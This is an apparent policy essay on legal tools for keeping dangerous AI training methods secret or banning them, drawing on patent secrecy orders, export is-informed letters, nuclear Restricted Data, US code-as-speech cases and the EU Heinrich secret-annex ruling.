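Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that private judgments can support safety standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, a laboratory can count how many test bombs an airport scanner misses, so the public can put some trust in a certificate even though the pass mark is secret. METR had to weigh evidence that supported several interpretations, and its team was not unanimous.

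Legislators are now asking to see that evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full report on November 27. Anthropic refused on December 4, citing the same reasons it gave for its redactions. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that the reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the report.

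A training ban could settle this dispute in advance by naming the legislators who may read the annex and the full reviews. It would have to provide them with a secure room and with cleared staff to advise them, because most legislators could not judge a training configuration on their own.

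## Secrecy orders and letters addressed to one developer

An agency can write to a single developer that already has the dangerous method, instead of preparing an annex for many readers. The wording can then be exact, because the recipient already knows most of what it describes. The United States has two established ways of doing this. A secrecy order forbids disclosure of an invention described in a patent application. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells a company that certain exports now need a licence.

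### How a patent secrecy order works

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a competent person in the field to make and use it. It is therefore a recipe, which the patent office normally publishes. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the US Code, lets the government block publication.

1. Patent office staff compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects. The work occupies only a few dozen of about 10,000 employees, according to a former patents commissioner whom IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes.
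2. If the subject is on the list, the office refers the application to an interested agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy. Everyone there who reads it must sign and date an acknowledgment.
3. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents has to issue a secrecy order.
4. The order lasts a year. The agency can renew it for another year, any number of times, by stating that the national interest still requires it.

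The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest mainly prevents disclosures that would break export law and lets the applicant use the technical data fairly widely. A stricter one requires the applicant to handle the data like any other classified material. A general order covers everything else, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department.

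Anyone who knows about the order and deliberately reveals the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to PolicyRisk's *§186 Penalty*. The applicant can also lose the right to a patent.

An applicant may petition for a permit to disclose the invention to particular people, or for the secrecy order to be changed or withdrawn. The patent office forwards the petition to the responsible defence agency, so the agency that wanted the order usually reviews its own decision. The applicant can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) objects that both steps stay inside the government and that an applicant can't simply ask a court to lift the order.

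Few applicants seek relief from a secrecy order. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year for withdrawal and 20 for disclosure or modification. It estimates that a withdrawal petition takes three hours of legal work at $447 an hour, or about $1,340, so cost is unlikely to be the main deterrent. Most orders cover government-sponsored work (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), and those applicants often have little reason to object. Private inventors have more reason to object but less information on which to base an argument, since applicants may never learn why an agency picked their invention, as Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.

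An applicant can also claim compensation from the agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 35, §183*, from the time the application is otherwise ready for approval until six years after the patent issues. If they can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. But it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned if it had to be kept secret. A congressional report in 1980 called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. A laboratory that had to abandon a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would have far better records of its loss. A training statute would need to settle in advance whether the government owes anything for such a loss.

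### How many orders there are, and how few end

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | Imposed | Lifted | Imposed on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (unofficial) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The patent office supplied the figures up to 2024, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, Hansen gives the total and the number of private inventors. The other two figures come from an unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which is dated before the year it describes, but they are consistent with the total: 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

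In 2024 the government lifted 40 of the 6,155 orders in force at the start of the year, or about 0.65%. If the same share were lifted each year, half would still be in force after 106 years. In fiscal 2018 the government lifted 77 of 5,784, or 1.3%, and at that rate half would remain after about 52 years. Annual renewal is therefore a weak check when the agency that wants secrecy only has to say that it still wants it.

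A low rate could also mean that most of the inventions are still dangerous to disclose, but outsiders can't check. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The figures don't show why the total nearly tripled in a year, and the Federation of American Scientists called an earlier set of figures "opaque and unrevealing". An agency that issued orders against training methods could publish similar counts without revealing much, but the counts would not show whether the orders were justified.

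### Orders on private inventors

Officials use the term "John Doe" order for a secrecy order on a private inventor who had no government support. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018 were John Doe orders. The Federation considers them constitutionally suspect as a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before publication.

A private inventor has almost no warning that an invention might draw a secrecy order. The list the screeners use is classified. The Federation obtained the 1971 edition, which included solar generators and inflatable boats alongside chemical weapons, but the government blacked out nearly all of a 2009 edition before releasing it. Nestor adds that the standard application form mentions secrecy orders and refers to a regulation that doesn't explain what might count as a threat.

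Secret criteria are easier to defend for secrecy orders than for a criminal ban, because an inventor commits no offence by inventing something on the secret list. The inventor has to keep quiet only once the order arrives, and the order covers a document the inventor wrote. An AI agency could likewise use a secret list to decide which developers to contact, and punish only those who disobeyed an order they had received.

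In April 1978, on the advice of the NSA, the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions. One was a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was the Phasorphone, which Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented to scramble voices against eavesdropping. The inventors objected in the press, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

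The orders specified exactly what each inventor had to keep secret, but they also made two obscure devices national news. This is Bostrom's *Spycatcher* problem, and it is worse for an order than for a statute because the recipient knows the secret and may be angry. The NSA then relied more on persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

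### Is-informed letters

US export rules normally list the goods that need a licence. They also let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on one company by telling it that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of, for example, military use. Only a designated senior official can authorise this notice. BIS can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS does not have to ask for public comment, and the requirement can take effect immediately.

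BIS doesn't publish the letters, but publicly traded companies that receive them often disclose them to investors. On August 26, 2022, the US government told the chip company Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips, which developers use to train AI, to China or Russia. Nvidia told its investors five days later, because about $400 million of sales were at risk that quarter. In its filing, Nvidia named the chips and said the requirement also covered future chips roughly as fast as the A100. Its competitor AMD disclosed a similar notice.

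A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence or ask for an exception. Nvidia, for example, quickly got permission for the exports it needed to finish developing the H100. A company can also appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, normally within 45 days. Challenging a letter in court is harder because Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions, though a company can still raise constitutional claims.

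The 2022 letters bound only the companies that received them. On October 7, 42 days after Nvidia's notice, BIS published a general rule with numerical limits on a chip's speed and its connections to other chips. Nvidia then began selling China the A800, a version of the A100 with connections just slow enough to avoid the licence requirement. The letters gave BIS time to write a rule for everyone, but the published limits showed engineers what to design around. Publishing a similar rule for a dangerous training method would reveal the recipe.

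In April 2025 the government used individual notice again, for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules. Nvidia warned that it could take charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, restricting their sales to China. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. On July 2, less than six weeks after the first of these letters, BIS withdrew the restrictions as part of a trade agreement with China.

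The letter's main advantage is speed, since a public rule can take 240 days. But the government can trade a restriction away for reasons unrelated to the original risk, and the public never sees the analysis that justified the restriction. If an agency lifted a training order during trade talks, other developers would be unsure whether the method had ever been dangerous.

BIS could not use these letters as a general training ban under existing law. The letters restrict exports and some kinds of help to foreign users, and a company that trains a model in its own American data centre and keeps it there might export nothing. Congress would need to create a domestic version.

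### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

In 2026 the NSA returned to cryptography, this time without any publicly known order. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

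*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer, and that Google had made similar but less extensive progress. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

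Accounts of what happened next differ. A Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. In it, the two companies say they have restricted access to their findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

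The NSA has also shown the companies a set of proposed rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency might get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit what customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the agency's early action on encryption.

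A patent secrecy order is written down, has an expiry date and can be appealed, even if the appeal route is weak. An informal request may have none of these features, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse it. But the NSA could have relied on patent law here only if the companies had applied for patents. AI laboratories can keep their methods as trade secrets instead, in which case patent screeners never see them.

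Even this cautious approach revealed some information. The government wanted organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it could not explain the urgency without saying that something was wrong. On December 2 the NSA and technology companies jointly announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. They added that the fault lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the main post-quantum standards. Defenders needed to know this, but rival codebreakers also learned that a weakness existed and roughly where not to look for it.

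Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports care about disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that people come to trust codes that survive attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement endorses the point about adversaries, even though its authors had reportedly paused their own work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

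OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause used up most of the American lead. Some foreign staff could also lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

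Goldwasser's argument applies only partly to training bans. A weakness in a code exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and finding it lets defenders replace the code. A dangerous training configuration may do no harm until somebody runs it, so a ban on full-scale runs sacrifices less useful knowledge than a ban on looking for weaknesses in codes. But small experiments could show developers how to recognise the danger, and an order that also stopped those experiments would leave developers less prepared when a foreign laboratory found the same method.

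### Adapting individual orders to training bans

A patent secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose an invention, but the statute doesn't forbid the inventor to use it in private. A laboratory could obey such an order and still train a dangerous model, as long as it didn't disclose the method, so a training order would have to prohibit the training run itself.

It could do so without describing the method. Suppose the cooking website files a training plan that includes the brevity reward. The agency could reply, "You may not carry out stage three of the plan you filed on March 3." The website would know exactly what it may not do, and an inspector could compare its logs with the plan, but a stranger who found the letter would learn almost nothing about the method.

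The website could then change one detail and claim to have a new plan. To prevent this, the order could require approval for any revised version of stage three. That would reveal less than a list of forbidden variations, though each approval would still give a small hint.

The recipient of an order also learns that the agency considers the method dangerous. This should help a careless developer, who may not have realised the danger. A reckless developer may see the order as confirmation that the method works, although the agency at least knows whom to watch. The agency should avoid sending a detailed order to developers who have not found the method, because the order would reveal it to them.

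Individual orders also affect the choice between clear and vague public wording. In the earlier example, clear text stopped eight of ten careless developers but enabled one reckless run, while vague text stopped five. Suppose the agency knows that three of the ten plan to use the dangerous configuration and sends each an order. If all three obey and vague text stops half of the other seven, 3.5 careless runs go ahead on average, compared with two careless runs and one reckless run under clear text. Clear text is then better only if the reckless run is less than 1.5 times as harmful as a careless one, down from three times without the orders. If the agency knows of none of the ten, it can't send them orders, and the threshold stays at three times.

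An individual order therefore depends on what the agency knows. Patent screeners learn about inventions because inventors want patents and US law restricts filing abroad before a review. An inventor can still sometimes publish first and apply within a year, and Nestor argues that 2013 changes to patent law made this problem worse. AI developers have no comparable reason to show the government a training plan. A law could require them to file plans for runs above a computing threshold, but the agency would still miss smaller runs and those of developers who didn't file.

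The law would also have to say whom the recipient may tell. A company may need to explain a cancelled run to its investors, as Nvidia explained its lost sales, and engineers need to know what to avoid when they join a new team. A permit could allow the company to disclose that an order exists and what it will cost, but not the stage of training or the reward it covers. Even that disclosure could prompt competitors to guess what the order covers if the company had already described its plans in public.

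A training order should expire unless the agency can justify it again, and a new reconstruction test could inform each renewal. If outside teams can now find the method, the agency may still need to ban it, but an order to one developer would not cover anyone else who had found it.

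## Making the information secret from the moment it exists

A born-secret rule automatically covers a whole field of information, so unlike an order to one developer, it applies even to a discoverer the agency has never heard of. The United States has had such a rule for nuclear weapons since 1946.

### What counts as Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Since a 1954 revision, it has covered "all data" on three subjects:

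- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information leaves the category only when the government removes it, usually by declassifying it.

For most other secrets, an official must decide that the information needs protection, and the government must own or control it. Restricted Data requires neither, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002). A physicist who works out a weapon design at home has produced Restricted Data even if no official knows about it. The Act forbids the physicist to pass the design to unauthorised people, but not to work it out. Without a clearance, the physicist might not be allowed to keep the notes.

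A born-secret rule, like a patent secrecy order, therefore does not by itself ban training. The Atomic Energy Act separately prohibits private people from making atomic weapons, and an AI statute would need a similar prohibition on the training run.

Congress first considered a narrower draft of the 1946 Act, which left basic science free and restricted only technical information. One witness told senators that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and the final Act covered nearly everything. AI has the same problem. For example, the statement that rewarding brevity makes recipe models drop allergy warnings is both a scientific finding and an instruction for building such a model.

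### The guides beneath the definition

The public definition gives away very little because it lists subjects, such as the design of nuclear weapons, rather than facts about them. But an engineer who wants to publish a paper needs to know whether a particular number in it is secret. The Department of Energy, which now administers Restricted Data, answers such questions in classification guides. These list individual statements about a subject and give the classification of each.

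Suppose a law made "all data on training recipe models" secret. Its classification guide might contain these entries:

| Statement | Classification |
|---|---|
| The choice of reward affects what a recipe model writes | Unclassified |
| Some rewards make models leave out safety information | Confidential |
| Rewards for brevity have this effect | Secret |
| Rewards for tidy layout do not | Secret |

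Anyone who obtained this guide would learn the method without seeing any technical reports, so a guide can itself be classified. The Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Part 1045*, in an older version of its classification rules, implies this by defining a source document as a classified document "other than a classification guide".

The department also publishes some guidance that is more detailed than the statute but less detailed than the guides. According to Quist, the department's 1998 regulations name 14 areas of information that officials should presume unclassified and six they should presume classified. An AI agency could do the same, but such a list would narrow the search for a dangerous method, as a list of permitted configurations would.

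Declassification can narrow the search in the same way. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* lists what the government has released since 1946, and warns that one decision can open large numbers of documents.

### Letting industry in

By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, which they couldn't do without Restricted Data. The revised Act allowed officials to declassify information if publication posed no "undue risk" to security. The older, stricter test had ruled out publication that would adversely affect security at all. In April 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, began issuing permits that gave companies access to secret information for civilian work.

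In the 1960s, the commission changed its mind about private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and asked four companies with permits to stop. They complied. Quist reports that other information, declassified between 1955 and 1978, helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress let the Department of Energy restrict some of this information again, but the department's regulations exempt documents that are already widely available, for example in public libraries.

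An AI agency would start from a harder position. In 1946 the government owned almost all the fissionable material in the country, and most nuclear information came from its own programme. Private companies and universities already have most of the knowledge about training AI, so the agency would have to take control of information that others had produced and were using.

### United States v. The Progressive

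In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused a similar request from the government.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He said his information was in the public domain and that ordinary citizens needed it to form opinions about nuclear weapons. On February 27, the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and on March 9 the government obtained a temporary order against publication.

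The government argued that public facts could become secret when someone drew them together. Later that month, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the trial judge replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction that would last until a full trial. He found that the article contained important concepts that had never been public. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also needs a large industry and many skilled people, but that it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

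The lawsuit helped to confirm the secret. Before it, a foreign weapons designer could not be sure that a freelance writer had got the physics right, but to win the injunction, the government had to persuade a judge that he had. Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that parts of the text described the "essential design and operation" of such weapons, and Warren repeated this in his public opinion. Warren also found that no public source contained "a correct description of the type of design" in American weapons, so readers could infer that Morland's version was right and the other published versions were wrong. An AI agency that sued to stop an article about a training method would provide the same confirmation.

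Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could correct the mistake, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. The argument is serious, but it can justify too much. Suppose a court counts wrongly suppressing an article as 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe as 1 million. On expected harm alone, it should stop any article that adds more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Almost any detailed article about a dangerous technology might fail that test.

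In September 1979, another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

The injunction had therefore delayed publication by about six months, and no higher court had decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts. A six-month delay could matter for an AI method that rivals would otherwise take a year to find, but only if the lawsuit didn't help them find it sooner.

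### SILEX

In 1992, Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, from the Federation of American Scientists. USEC, an American enrichment company, later acquired the technology. In June 2001, the US government classified parts of it as Restricted Data because the same process could enrich uranium for weapons.

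Under the 1998 regulations, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately produced information. They must do so personally and in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly. SILEX was the first case under these rules, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), and an official said the owners would not contest the decision. In a later correction, Secrecy News reported that the government had treated earlier private work on lasers as classified, including some fusion research at KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

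The owners had a reason to cooperate because the rule restricted what they could disclose but still let them use the process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina, although FAS and other arms-control advocates warned that the technology could help weapons spread. A laboratory could not use a training method that the government had banned, so it would have more reason to go to court.

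SILEX also shows that "born secret" can be misleading. The government announced its decision nine years after the process was invented. The rules for new enrichment methods allow open research until the work shows a "reasonable potential" to separate useful quantities of material, and only then does the information become classified. A public notice in 1972 told researchers to contact the Atomic Energy Commission once they had demonstrated a working process.

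The public announcement let citizens know that the government had used an unusual power, but it also revealed to other countries that American officials took SILEX seriously. An AI agency could announce that it had classified one privately developed training method, without naming the method or the company.

### Whether training code is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher argue that it probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which nobody can read as an expression of ideas. They add that courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work.

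Mark and Scher say that enforcing a classification rule against AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume that such bans on publication are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judge Warren found that the government had met that test, but in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the Supreme Court found that it had not, and allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

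Mark and Scher also conclude that no agency can classify privately produced AI research without a new law. Courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 reporting rules, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep research secret. A new statute would grant that power, but the government would still have to pass the First Amendment test.

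US appeals courts have disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects computer code:

- **Bernstein (1999):** A professor wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version people can read, was expressive as cryptographers used it. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding.
- **Junger (2000):** The Sixth Circuit went further in a similar case and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score.
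- **Corley (2001):** The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech between programmers, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The ban was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.
- **Defense Distributed (2026):** The Third Circuit dismissed a challenge to a New Jersey law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns to unlicensed people. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that anyone who claims protection for code must show that they use it to express something. Purely functional code doesn't qualify.

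The law journal comment *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the Third Circuit's approach "a new test and a new obstacle". In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported on September 25 that the court had told New Jersey to reply. The court could still decline to take the case.

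The newer ruling also weakens part of Mark and Scher's argument about weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and say that *Bernstein* denied object code protection. Krause points out that the court in *Bernstein* "express[ed] no opinion" on object code. But her test might still leave most weights unprotected, because people mainly use them to run a model.

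A rule about the cooking website's brevity reward could restrict several different acts, and the precedents would affect each one differently:

| Restricted act | Likely position in court |
|---|---|
| Training a model with the reward | Weak claim to protection, since the Second Circuit holds that instructions to a computer are not speech |
| Supplying ready-to-run code to customers | Unsettled; the Third Circuit would ask whether the code expresses anything, while *Junger* protects source code in general |
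| Publishing the code in a research paper | Probably speech, though a rule aimed at what the code does could survive, as in *Corley* |
| Explaining the reward in plain English | Clearly speech, so the government would need to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Publishing the model's weights | Undecided; Mark and Scher expect no protection |

Researchers challenging a secrecy rule could argue that the cases on code hardly help the government, because "Do not reward brevity" is an English sentence that contains the whole secret. It is also a safety warning that careless developers need. Secrecy may have nearly kept such a warning from workers during the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told staff only what their own jobs required. Workers at a uranium plant in Tennessee reportedly learned about the risk of an accidental chain reaction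 only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. Quist doubts the danger was real, since the plant had already allowed for the problem and later measurements showed that its equipment was safe.

The government's best reply is that a training method may be easier to use than the article in *The Progressive*. Warren stopped that article's publication even though a reader would also have needed a large industry to use it. If a reader needs only rented computers, publication leads more directly to harm. The government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent would fit better with AI that helps make biological weapons than with the more speculative risk of losing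 control of AI.

The government would still need strong evidence that the method is dangerous. Nuclear officials could point to the effects of actual bombs, but an AI agency might have only a small experiment and a forecast. A ban on training runs would therefore be much easier to defend than a ban on describing them.

### Secrecy or scarce material

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have any. Secrecy may be part of the reason they haven't spread further, but so is the difficulty of producing plutonium and enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told senators in 1945 that obtaining the material had been harder than building the bomb. The two explanations are hard to separate because the government also kept ways of producing the material secret. In the graphite case, secrecy about one measurement might have affected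 how well Germany could produce it.

Secrecy also drew attention to the subject being hidden. According to Quist, a Soviet expert noticed that American journals were publishing very little about the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. If AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of reward, their competitors could similarly conclude that the research had been made secret.

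AI differs from nuclear weapons in how large a share of the development time a published method can save. Suppose a country needs two years to work out a bomb design and then ten years to produce the material. Publishing the design cuts the total from 12 years to 10, or by about 17%. Suppose an AI laboratory needs 12 months to find a dangerous method and then one month to rent computers and train the model. Publishing the method cuts the total from 13 months to one, or by about 92%.

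Secrecy would therefore matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A single leak would also do more damage, because a stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium, but thousands of people might be able to use a stolen training method. Leaks are also easier now. In 2023, classified US documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service.

The largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce. A government could control those chips as it controls uranium and use secrecy as a second barrier. But chip controls would do little to stop someone from making a small change to an existing model. A born-secret rule might delay the spread of a method for making such a change by some months, but it probably couldn't contain the method for decades.

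The enrichment rules suggest a narrower design than making all AI training research secret. Researchers could work and publish freely until an experiment showed that a method was dangerous. They would then have to report it and hold back publication while the agency decided what to do. This would leave most research alone, but it would depend on researchers recognising the danger before they told colleagues or posted the code. The wait would still be a prior restraint, so Mark and Scher's safeguards for licensing schemes would be a sensible minimum: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify its refusal.

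## Notice, court review and trial under a partly secret rule

A developer charged under a partly secret ban could object that no court should punish it for breaking a rule it couldn't read, even if it accepts that the government may hide a dangerous method. In the United States this objection rests on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, and in Europe on a similar principle called legal certainty.

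### Why law has to be public

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is to write a code and keep it secret. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of these ways had not produced a legal system, because subjects cannot obey rules they have no way of knowing.

Fuller conceded that few people ever read statutes. He thought governments should publish them anyway, because other people copy the few who do. Publication also lets citizens criticise the rules and check whether officials follow them. Even if an annex is restricted, some copying could still happen, since cleared staff at one laboratory could set habits that others pick up.

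In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the law professor David Pozen distinguishes deep secrets, which outsiders don't suspect exist, from shallow ones, where outsiders know that something is being kept from them. An annex mentioned in a public statute is a shallow secret. It is more defensible than a deep one because citizens can ask who has read it and how long it is, and can campaign to repeal it. But knowing that the annex exists doesn't tell a developer whether it bans a planned training run. Rudesill's proposed limits on secret law, which rule out secret crimes altogether, are meant to address that problem.

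### What fair notice requires

Under the vagueness doctrine, US courts refuse to enforce a law if it "fails to give ordinary people fair notice of the conduct it punishes". The Ninth Circuit quoted this Supreme Court test in *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019) when it rejected a challenge to the criteria for the No Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from flights.

The vagueness doctrine also protects people from arbitrary enforcement, since loose wording lets officials choose whom to punish. A restricted annex can reduce that risk but doesn't give developers fair notice. If the public clause forbids "harmful rewards" and a secret annex lists them precisely, every inspector applies the same standard, but the developer still has to guess what it is.

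Following the Supreme Court, Lynch (2013) explained in *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not merely because that fact is difficult to prove. By that standard, a ban on rewards "likely to remove allergy warnings" is less vague than a ban on "irresponsible" rewards, even if experts would disagree about what is likely.

### The passenger with the tennis racquets

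On September 25, 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the plane. The staff treated the racquets as prohibited under EU rules, but the European Commission had never published the relevant annex.

*A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Communities, gives the facts of the case. A public regulation of 2002 banned bludgeons, such as baseball clubs "or similar instruments". In 2003 the Commission put more detailed measures in a secret annex, which it amended in 2004. In the preamble to the amendment, the Commission said passengers needed clear information about prohibited articles, but it still didn't publish the annex.

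Heinrich went to court in Austria, and the Austrian judges asked the EU's highest court whether an unpublished rule could bind anyone. Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general advising the court, found a "fundamental absurdity" in the Commission's position. The Commission had described some of the banned items in a January 2004 press release. If the law required it to keep the list secret, the press release was illegal, and if not, it should have published the list properly. Sharpston proposed declaring the whole regulation non-existent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the implementing regulation on aviation security* (2008).

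In March 2009 the judges chose a narrower remedy, holding that the annex had no binding force "in so far as it seeks to impose obligations on individuals". Timmermans (2009), writing for the court in *Gottfried Heinrich*, said that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations. The court never established whether the annex mentioned tennis racquets. It said only that the annex might have changed the public list and that any such change could not be enforced against passengers.

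The 2002 regulation allowed secrecy only for equipment criteria and tests, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exemptions. A list of forbidden luggage did not fit any of these categories. An AI law could authorise a broader secret annex, but that might not be enough, because the court also relied on the EU treaty, which requires the EU to publish its regulations.

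In Timmermans, the Commission had to publish changes to the list whether they bound individuals directly or told national governments to bind them. An EU agency therefore couldn't send 27 governments a secret list of banned training methods and have them enforce it against developers who had never seen it.

### How the EU rebuilt its aviation rules

The EU had started to change its aviation law before the judgment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), adopted that March, generally requires the Commission to publish measures that directly affect passengers, but treats measures that contain sensitive security information as classified.

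Four months after Sharpston's opinion, the European Commission issued new detailed rules in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 820/2008* (2008). The Commission had reviewed the secret annex and found that many of the measures "need not be kept secret". It published those and moved the rest, such as technical specifications for screening equipment, to a separate decision addressed to the member states. Agence Europe (2008) reported that the old secrecy had provoked "bitter criticism", especially from the European Parliament and the court. An AI agency could expect a similar result if it classified a whole annex without checking each entry.

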